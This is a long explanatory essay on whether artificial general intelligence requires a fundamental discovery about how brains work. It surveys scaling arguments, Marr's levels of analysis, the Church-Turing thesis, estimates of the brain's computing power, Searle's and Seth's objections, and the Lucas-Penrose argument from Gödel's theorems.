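# Does artificial general intelligence require a fundamental discovery about how brains produce general intelligence?

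## What exactly is said to be missing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Computer scientists have pursued something like it since the 1950s, and they disagree about what is still needed. Some expect larger and better-trained versions of existing systems to reach AGI. Others think a basic discovery is missing, and a few of them think it has to come from studying the brain, the one object known to have general intelligence.

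Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds the first view. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel he had believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that stays useful at any scale, and a couple of technical measures that keep the arithmetic stable. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch holds that nobody yet knows what brains do when they think, and that AGI requires an idea about what kind of process that is. His essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, predates today's language models. Its claim that the field had made no progress now looks wrong, but its underlying complaint that builders of AGI cannot say what they are trying to build does not depend on when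 it was written.

### How a neural network learns

Understanding Amodei's list requires some idea of how current systems are made. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, and large models now have hundreds of billions of them. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in Transformer, traces neural networks to the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s.

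The parameters start out random. The network receives an input and produces an output, and a loss function measures the error in that output as a single number, the loss *L*. A learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, then changes the parameters to reduce *L*. For each parameter *w*, gradient descent computes how *L* would respond to a small change in *w* and moves *w* slightly in the direction that lowers *L*. The new value is *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats with the next batch of examples.

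A large language model (LLM) is a neural network first trained to predict text. It reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave the token that came next a probability of 0.2, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6; at a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2. After the model has trained on trillions of tokens, developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a reward function scores its success. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, while scores for other tasks may come from human judgements. When training ends, the developers freeze the parameters, which set the strengths of the network's connections. The model can still learn from the text it is given, but this doesn't change its parameters.

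Examples alone never settle how a learner should treat the next case. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule "add two" and infinitely many other rules. Any learner that generalises must therefore favour some rules over others, and the assumptions behind that preference are its inductive bias. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now heads Convergent Research, gave Patel the example of vision systems designed on the assumption that objects are bounded by surfaces and that one surface can hide another. A system with that knowledge built in should need less training.

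More varied training data can also supply some missing abilities. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow set of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages, and it could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, though nobody had trained it to do so. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as the range of training tasks widens. This is an insider's recollection, and his company sells such models. But it shows why people on his side are slow to infer a missing principle from a missing ability, since more varied data has supplied such an ability at least once.

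### What would count as success

Whether anything is missing depends partly on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, defines it as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. The paper tests for this with the kinds of task that psychologists have long used to measure separate human abilities. Both models it scored, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), fell short. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), they did well on knowledge but badly on some underlying abilities, especially storing long-term memories, and the standard requires parity in every ability. Ethan Mollick applied a looser test to a newer model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can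 be done on a computer, and answered "almost".

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that we should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience, rather than by its performance. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so we rightly take the skill as a sign of a general ability to learn. We can't infer the same from a chess program's skill, because its makers may have programmed the skill by hand or given the system enormous amounts of practice. In Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

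Suppose a machine can do every task on the psychologists' list, but only after training on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. It is AGI by the performance standard, and its makers needed no new theory of learning. It may still fall well short of Chollet's standard, and a better principle of learning is the most obvious thing it might lack. *"Learn and do the full range"* requires both learning and performance, so a machine that did every existing job but could not learn a new one would fail.

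Researchers also disagree about whether to use humans as the yardstick. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects it on the grounds that human cognition is not truly general, and proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. Current systems now have some success on tests of that sort. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, places a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. *PotARCin* (2026) examines what a high score proves on the original ARC tasks, where models now score nearly as high as possible. It asks whether a solver that produces the right grid has gained a skill it can reuse on closely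 related problems.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of Astra. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. If they were right under a demanding definition, the dispute about a missing discovery would be over, because engineers would have built AGI without it.

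### What a principle of the brain could be

If AI lacks something that brains have, the missing piece might concern what brains compute, the method they use, or the tissue that does the computing. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr insisted on distinguishing these three. He wrote that we can't understand perception by studying only neurons, just as we can't understand flight by studying only feathers, because feathers make sense only once we understand aerodynamics.

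Marr explained his three levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A register adds because addition fits what we expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm. A register may use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. One that used binary numerals would need different steps to reach the same total. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the algorithm. A child can add by the same method as the register, using nerve cells instead of wires and transistors.

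The levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The scheme also fits artificial networks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science identifies the top level of a deep network as its objective, the middle level as its architecture and learning procedure, and the bottom level as its chips and software.

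A "principle of the brain" could be the goal towards which the brain trains itself. Marblestone's favourite candidate is of this kind. He suspects that evolution gave us many specific loss functions, which switch on in different brain regions at different ages, whereas AI developers prefer a few simple ones. The principle could instead be the brain's learning algorithm, which might or might not resemble gradient descent. Or it could be some property of living tissue, though if Marr is right that the levels are only loosely related, such a property would matter to AI only if no other hardware could do the same job.

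The loose fit also weakens the case for needing brain research in another way, because the brain's algorithm may be only one of several methods of being intelligent. A discovery at the top level, about what any general intelligence has to compute, would be harder to do without, but it might not require neuroscience, just as aerodynamics did not require ornithology. Some philosophers of science think that Marr separated the levels too sharply, and that a proper explanation of the brain has to cover all of them at once. If they are right, the brain's principle may be hard to separate from its tissue and restate as a program.

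### Four claims

The boldest position, the new-physics claim, is that AGI needs physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose is its best-known defender. If he is right, no program for existing kinds of computer will ever produce AGI.

The brain-principle claim is that AGI needs a discovery, made by studying brains, of how they produce general intelligence. Marblestone comes close to making this claim. He told Patel that the way to find out how the brain learns so much from so little is to make neuroscience a far more powerful field. But he called his idea about loss functions a hunch, and suspecting that AI has neglected something useful is weaker than claiming that AGI requires it.

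The new-idea claim is that AGI requires a basic discovery, which may come from any field. Deutsch looks for it in philosophy. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, looks for it in machine learning. He says that enlarging LLMs alone will not produce human-level AI, and favours systems that predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the raw words or pixels. Amodei makes the engineering claim, that more computing power, more data and gradual improvement of known methods are enough.

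This last claim contradicts the other three, because if known methods are enough, no discovery on the scale of new physics or a principle of the brain is needed. The other three are more compatible with each other. The brain-principle claim says that a discovery is needed and that it must come from the brain; Deutsch accepts the first part and rejects the second. Someone who believes new physics is needed could accept both parts, if the unknown processes occur in neurons and could be noticed only there. But the brain-principle claim does not depend on new physics. Marblestone compares the brain's innate loss functions to a lot of Python code, which an ordinary computer can run. Evidence against Penrose's view therefore does not weaken Marblestone's, and evidence that LLMs have hit a limit would not favour either view over LeCun's.

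### Three meanings of "requires"

People who say that AGI "requires" a discovery may mean that it is logically necessary, so that no AGI could exist without it, however much time and money people spent. They may mean that it is necessary in practice, so that AGI is conceivable without the discovery, but nobody would find a way to build it or be able to afford it. Or they may mean only that the discovery is the quickest way to AGI.

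These claims need different evidence. A claim of logical necessity needs something like a proof, and a single counterexample would refute it. A claim of practical necessity depends on costs and on how likely people are to find a solution by chance, so it could be true in 2012 and false in 2026. Building AGI without such a discovery would not refute the claim about speed, because AGI might have come sooner with it.

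Zhangir Azerbayev (2022) presents the practical question as an invented dialogue. Gottfried thinks that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, and points to the child who learns what a giraffe is from one photograph. Edmund replies that the child starts with the results of millions of years of evolution in its genes, while a network starts blank. Gottfried answers that people can then read the finished algorithm out of the genome. They end up disagreeing about whether that algorithm is simple enough for people to work out. Gottfried gives it a 95% chance and Edmund about 1%, and Edmund would rather let machines find their own algorithm by training on data. But even if people can decipher the brain's algorithm, that shows only that a breakthrough is possible. AGI might not require it, because a trained network might reach AGI first.

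Amodei makes a similar distinction. Patel raised an objection to him, which Patel loosely attributed to the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that a system with the true core of human learning would not need costly, purpose-built practice to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that models need far more data than people do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it probably does not matter. So one can hold that brains have a principle AI lacks and still deny that AGI requires it in practice.

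### Discovery or improvement

The engineering claim allows for "gradual improvement", while the other claims require a "discovery", so we need a way to tell the two apart. Marr's levels provide a workable test. A fundamental discovery changes what people think an intelligent system has to compute, or supplies a new kind of method for computing it, and more of the old method would not have been enough. Cleaner data, faster chips and a more stable training run are improvements, even when they take great ingenuity.

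The transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, is a borderline case between a discovery and a rearrangement of known parts. Earlier language networks mostly processed a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, lets each position in the text draw directly on the others, with learned weights that set how much each one counts, and it can process all the positions at once during training. Its designers kept gradient descent and the familiar loss functions, and they took the weighting technique, known as attention, from earlier networks. Although the parts were known, the transformer's consequences make it look more like a discovery, because developers found after 2017 how far they could improve language models simply by making them bigger.

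Whether the transformer counts as a discovery or an improvement affects the strength of the engineering claim. If it was a discovery, the claim has a poor record, because the progress its supporters admire depended on a new idea introduced less than ten years ago. If it was an improvement, the claim is safer but less informative, because the next invention of the same size would also count in its favour. By the test above, the transformer was an improvement, though a very large one, because it brought no new account of intelligence and no new learning rule. LeCun's proposal to change what a network predicts would better qualify as a discovery, if it worked.

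## Can a computer in principle do whatever a brain does?

Deutsch, LeCun, Marblestone and Amodei disagree about what AGI still needs, but all of them assume that an ordinary computer could run it if someone had the right program. Only the new-physics claim denies this. The usual argument for the assumption has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone wants, given enough time and memory.
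3. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would respond to the same inputs with the same outputs.
4. Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do.

If all four premises are true, some program for an ordinary computer would be as intelligent as a person, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise. Dualists reject premise 1 because they think something non-physical acts on the brain. Penrose rejects premise 2 because he thinks the brain uses physical processes no computer can reproduce. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith also reject premise 2, but because they think the brain is too complex for anyone to model. The objection that brains are analogue and noisy applies to premises 2 and 3. The philosopher John Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but disputes premise 4. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who suspects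 that minds need living matter, mostly does the same.

### Turing's universal machine

People often defend premise 2 by citing Alan Turing's work. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and a fixed, finite table specifies what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next, based on that symbol and the machine's current state. Turing then showed that one such machine could imitate all the others. If its tape contains a description of another machine followed by that machine's input, this universal machine follows the description and produces the same output.

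Apart from its limited memory, a modern computer is a universal machine. This is why the same laptop can play chess and calculate taxes, and why Turing could write in 1948 that "the office work of 'programming'" would replace the engineering of separate machines for separate jobs.

A universal machine may not be able to imitate a brain. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do with pencil and paper by following fixed instructions. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as a common mistake to think that Turing's results guarantee a simulation of the brain, or of physical systems in general. Turing proved that there are functions no Turing machine can compute, including the one that gives, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a brain's behaviour depended on such a function, no program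 could reproduce that behaviour. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether a finished neuroscience will need one.

In 1992 Searle granted that a digital computer could simulate the brain, but he mistakenly thought that this followed trivially from Church's thesis. He may have been right that a computer could simulate the brain, but his argument also needed a premise about physics.

### What Deutsch showed in 1985

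The missing premise is the physical Church-Turing thesis, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process to any desired accuracy, given enough time and memory. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed a stricter version as a principle of physics, requiring the simulation to be perfect. By his definition, a computer perfectly simulates a system if, when the two are prepared equivalently, no series of measurements on their outputs could statistically distinguish them.

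By this standard, an ordinary computer fails even in classical physics. A classical quantity such as a voltage varies continuously, and a Turing machine has too few possible inputs to match every value, so it can only approximate them ever more closely. Deutsch therefore designed, on paper, a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can be in combinations of 0 and 1. He showed that it could perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with a limited number of states that measurement could tell apart. A Turing machine can still compute every function of whole numbers that Deutsch's machine can. An ordinary computer can also calculate, to any accuracy, how such a quantum system will behave, but the known methods can take exponentially longer as the system grows.

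Deutsch did not show that everything in nature is a system of this kind, and he wrote that the question had to remain open until physicists understood the universe better. He did have some evidence, since the theory of black holes suggests that a region with surface area *A* can have at most exp(*Ac*³/4ħ*G*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere large enough to hold a human brain, this limit is finite, at about *e* to the power 10⁶⁸.

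By 2012 Deutsch had become more confident. Searle had complained that comparing the mind to a program was just the latest in a series of metaphors, after steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replied in his essay for the Oxford Martin School that the comparison is not a metaphor, because universality follows from the known laws of physics. His 1985 wording was more careful, since the known laws may not be the final ones. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three physical versions of the thesis and conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of them is true.

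The argument about AGI needs the thesis to hold only for brains. An uncomputable process inside a black hole would refute the general thesis, but premise 2 could still be true of brains. Physicists have thoroughly tested the laws that govern matter at the temperatures and energies in a brain, and they have not yet found a process under those conditions that a computer could not approximate. Premise 2 is still an empirical claim, but it is much safer as a claim about brains than about the whole universe.

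### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned the argument into a prediction. He defined emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He reasoned that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI of at least human level. He concluded that such an AI will exist before long unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

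Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, and "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart and the liver appear to. He supported the second premise by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and by pointing to the steady growth of biological knowledge. The third premise follows largely from his stipulation that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave.

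Chalmers's conclusion does not mention computers, so he could answer Penrose quickly. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could build a device that relies on the same processes, and that device would count as AI. But it would not show that a computer can do what a brain does, so Chalmers's answer defends a weaker conclusion than the one the four premises are meant to support. He gave the same reply to Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. An artificial system need not work that way either, and today's LLMs do not work by applying rules to symbols.

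Chalmers took dualism more seriously than most defenders of AI do because he has some sympathy for it as a theory of consciousness. But dualism blocks the argument only if a non-physical mind changes what neurons do and no machine could emulate or recreate its influence. Chalmers saw little evidence for this, though he did not think the matter settled.

### How large a computer?

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and each has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Most neurons are quiet most of the time, partly because spikes cost energy, and the average rate is probably between one spike every ten seconds and one every second. When a spike reaches a synapse, a simulation must work out its effect on the receiving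 neuron. That takes one arithmetical operation if the program merely adds a number, and perhaps a hundred if it also tracks how the effect rises, fades and alters the synapse. Multiplying these figures gives the computing power:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Operations per spike at each synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
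| Operations per second | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

Joe Carlsmith got the same range from the same method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. After comparing it with other methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. The higher figure is based on a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

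NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in AI, and its successor, the B200, performs about twice as many. One chip therefore matches the middle estimate. The company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Together they could perform about 10²⁰ operations per second, which is a thousand times the high estimate in the table but a tenth of Carlsmith's outer figure.

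This comparison overstates how well the chips would perform. They reach those speeds only when data arrives fast enough, and the scattered, irregular signals in a brain simulation would make that difficult. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would also fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. The estimate assumes that the chemistry inside each cell matters only through its effect on spikes and synapses. If a simulation had to follow individual molecules, it would need far more computation than the table shows.

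Above all, the comparison leaves out the program. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on the middle estimate a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 still fell well short of an educated adult on the test by Hendrycks and his co-authors. This calculation ignores whatever evolution contributed before birth, and on the high estimate the brain would have performed more operations than GPT-4's training. Still, it suggests that a shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for what GPT-4 couldn't do. Chalmers judged in 2010 that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware.

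### Analogue signals and noise

A digital computer works in discrete steps with rounded numbers, while voltages in a neuron vary continuously. The rounding would matter if thought depended on the digits the computer drops. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a single quantity with infinitely many exact digits could in theory encode the answers to an uncomputable problem, one answer per digit. But reading the answers would require measuring or preparing the quantity with unlimited precision, and there is no evidence that anyone or anything can do this.

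The brain is unlikely to be an exception because it is so noisy. Noise wipes out the fine detail that a computer would struggle to represent, which makes brains easier to simulate in this respect. A neuron's voltage ranges over roughly 100 millivolts. If random fluctuations blur it by a few tenths of a millivolt, other neurons can distinguish a few hundred levels at most, whereas a computer using standard 32-bit numbers can distinguish about sixteen million over a similar range.

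Because brains are noisy, a simulation can't be expected to match one spike for spike. There are more infinite random sequences than there are programs, so a truly random process that ran forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could generate. But a brain wouldn't repeat its own spikes exactly either, if someone could rewind it and run it again. Randomness also doesn't give the brain an extra ability to solve problems, because nobody can use a purely random process to get the answers they want. A programmer can supply the simulation with random numbers so that it produces the same range of responses as the brain, with the same probabilities. Premise 3 should claim only this statistical match, which is all that Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation requires.

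### Too complex to model?

A simulation of a digital machine computes exactly what the machine computes, but a simulation of a brain, like one of the weather, would only approximate how the system develops. How good the approximation can be depends on the system, how much people know about it, the simplifications they make and their computing resources. Landgrebe and Smith think that for the brain it can never be good enough.

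In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system in a strict sense. Such a system constantly takes in energy, changes with its surroundings and develops new kinds of behaviour. Equations that fit it today may therefore not fit it tomorrow, whereas the same few equations have described the solar system for as long as anyone has observed it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence, because computers can run only mathematical models, and these can describe complex systems only in part.

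An emulator would model the brain's parts, such as membranes, channels and synapses, and any new behaviour of the whole would emerge from them. It would not need a set of equations for the whole person, which nobody can write down. The laws that govern the parts stay the same when someone changes their mind. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that no one could measure so many parts or compute their interactions, and they may be right. But that objection is practical, and premise 2 allows unlimited time and memory.

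They also set a higher standard for a model than AGI requires. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months from now, because small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Their models still produce realistic weather, with storms of the right kinds in the right seasons. An emulated brain might likewise diverge from the original within seconds and think different thoughts, yet be just as good at mathematics. It would be useless for predicting what a particular person will do next, but building AGI doesn't require such predictions.

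AGI may not require a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter of their book to arguing that machines will not master human language. LLMs now sustain long conversations on almost any subject, although nobody gave them a mathematical model of a speaker. This counts heavily against the inference that if nobody can model a system, no machine can do what it does. It doesn't refute the whole book, which sets a high standard for mastery.

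### A simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. An engineer and neuroscientist makes a similar point in *The modern phlogiston*, published in The Conversation. A trainee pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne, and a computer running a model of fire does not burst into flames. He compares researchers who try to produce AGI on a computer to people who build one flight simulator after another and wonder why they never arrive. He would rather build artificial brain tissue from inorganic materials, so that it physically reproduced the brain's electrical pulses and electromagnetic fields instead of simulating them.

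Some simulations, however, do produce the real thing. A simulated cash register adds up the bill correctly, and a move by a simulated chess player is a legal move in a real game. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2014) illustrates the difference with a trip to Paris. A simulated trip leaves the traveller where she was, so it fails as a visit, but it works if she only wanted to know the route. We have to ask whether what intelligence produces is more like the visit or the route.

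Most of the tasks in the definition of AGI call for information, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a translation, which is just as correct if it comes from a simulation. Where a task needs physical effects, engineers can connect the simulation to equipment that produces them. The brain itself affects the world mainly by sending signals to muscles and glands, and a computer can send signals to motors, as an autopilot does when it flies an aircraft.

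This would not have persuaded Searle, because his argument was about understanding. He accepted that a machine might behave exactly as if it understood, but denied that such behaviour was enough for understanding. Ned Block attacked premise 4 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

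Block's machine would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it doesn't undermine practical tests of intelligence. It is a good reason to reject a purely behavioural definition of intelligence, but it doesn't count much against brain emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal process as well as its replies. Chalmers argues on similar grounds that a system with the brain's computational structure would also have the inner aspects of a mind. He doesn't need this claim for the emulation argument, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

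### Living matter and consciousness

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth doubts that anyone can separate a brain's program from its tissue the way people can separate a computer's program from its hardware. Neurons must keep themselves alive, and their signalling is closely linked to their metabolism. He suspects that consciousness depends on these living processes, in which case a computer might be very intelligent without being conscious.

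That last possibility would allow nearly everything that AGI requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, takes a very different view from Seth's, and in an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT he described intelligence as prediction that does not depend on any particular material. Yet Seth could accept that a silicon machine might do every intellectual task that people do, and still deny that it feels anything. His view does affect how much computing power it would take to copy a brain. If metabolism changes how neurons process signals, a faithful simulation must include it, and the low estimates of the brain's computing power are wrong.

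A defender of Searle or Seth might answer that human thought depends partly on consciousness, so a machine without it would be less capable. According to *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, on the Alignment Forum, the most debated assumption may be that an emulation could be conscious or that human intelligence doesn't depend on consciousness. But the argument doesn't require settling either point. If consciousness affects what people do, it does so by changing what their neurons do. When those changes follow physical laws that a computer can simulate, an accurate simulation includes them and behaves accordingly. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, a machine can match human competence without it. The objection therefore works only if consciousness acts on neurons from outside physics, which means rejecting premise 1, or through uncomputable physics, as Penrose proposes.

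Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagreed about machine consciousness in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation published by Walker. Deutsch thought any AGI would have subjective experience, because there is nothing in the head except computation. Pinker answered that a machine could have a general ability to solve problems with "no one home". Neither used consciousness as a reason to doubt that a computer could have that ability.

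### A program that nobody has found

Pinker accepted that a universal machine could in theory hold a conversation, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. He added that no company would get to AGI just by building one. Deutsch agreed, and said that such a machine lacks knowledge. Universality proves only that some program for AGI exists. Once computers are large enough, the real problem is to create the knowledge needed to write that program.

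Finding an AGI program by trying every possible program is hopeless. There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of just 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, and an AGI program is likely to be far longer. Developers must instead design the program, copy it from a brain or train a system until it finds a suitable one. Deutsch thinks design will have to wait for a philosophical account of how people create new explanations, while Amodei is relying on training.

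A second kind of universality has encouraged people to share Amodei's bet. A large enough neural network can approximate practically any well-behaved function from inputs to outputs. Agüera y Arcas recalled inferring from this, well before LLMs, that some arrangement of artificial neurons could probably do what brains do. His interviewer, John Gabrieli Buchet, pointed out that the series expansions used by the mathematician Norbert Wiener may have been universal approximators too, but that this didn't tell anyone what a system built on them could learn in practice, and Agüera y Arcas agreed. No theorem about what either method could represent would have predicted that neural networks would learn language from data when Wiener's series did not.

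## Does thinking depend on physics that no computer can reproduce?

Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical system but denies that a computer could simulate all of it. He first argues from mathematical logic that human understanding cannot be a computation, and then suggests where in physics, and where in the brain, something non-computable might happen. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, took this to mean that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics. When Penrose (1996) answered his critics, he was willing to assume for the sake of discussion that his claims about physics and biology depend entirely on whether his logical argument is sound.

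### A true sentence that a system cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both must be explicit enough for a computer to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that, for every consistent system capable of some elementary arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements the system can neither prove nor disprove.

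Gödel began by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose each symbol has a number, and a short formula consists of symbols 3, 1 and 5. Its code could be 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁵, or 75,000. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so the formula can be recovered from the code. A proof is a series of formulas, so it can have a code number too. A computer can then use arithmetic to check whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another.

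For any such system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) which states, in arithmetical terms, that no number codes a proof of G(F) in F. Suppose F did prove G(F). That proof would have a code number, and F could prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of G(F). F would then also prove the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). Since this is what G(F) states, G(F) is then true.

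This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within F if F includes slightly more arithmetic. F can therefore prove that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a sentence a formal system F cannot prove is always provable in some other system, if only because someone can add it to F as an axiom. The enlarged system then has an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel therefore did not find truths that nobody can ever prove, though people often think he did.

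Penrose preferred a version about computers, which goes back to Turing. Number all the programs that take a single whole number as input, and let C*q*(*n*) be program *q* running on input *n*. Let A be a program for detecting computations that never stop. Given *q* and *n*, A stops only if C*q*(*n*) runs for ever. Now apply A only to programs running on their own number, so that *n* equals *q*. This procedure needs only one input, so it is itself in the list, say as program *k*. Applying A to C*k*(*k*) is therefore the same computation as C*k*(*k*). If A stopped, that same computation would have to run for ever, which is a contradiction. So C*k*(*k*) never stops, and we know this even though A cannot detect it.

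### From Gödel's sentence to the mind

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds cannot be machines. His argument runs as follows:

1. If a person's mind were a machine, some formal system F would prove exactly the arithmetical statements that the person can establish.
2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
4. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
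5. The person can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, so F does not match the person's mind after all.

The argument does not depend on which system F is, so it should work against any machine. An obvious response is to program the machine to keep adding its own Gödel sentences to its axioms. Lucas answered that a machine with this program is a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence that takes the program into account. Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not have to, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must name a particular machine, and he could then find its Gödel sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes his later description of the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof".

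In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself claimed only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first alternative but acknowledged that his theorems did not rule out the second. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) states the first alternative more exactly, as the claim that no idealised finite machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised human mind. Lucas and Penrose, unlike Gödel, think his theorems prove this.

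### Do we know that we are consistent?

Most critics attack step 4. Gödel proved only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. The person has an advantage only if they can see that F *is* consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail.

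Experts cannot always tell whether a system is consistent. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems might not apply to a system of logic Church had devised. His students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved the system inconsistent. Gottlob Frege's earlier attempt to found arithmetic on set theory had failed because it was also inconsistent. A system that captured everything a human brain can do in mathematics would be vastly larger than either.

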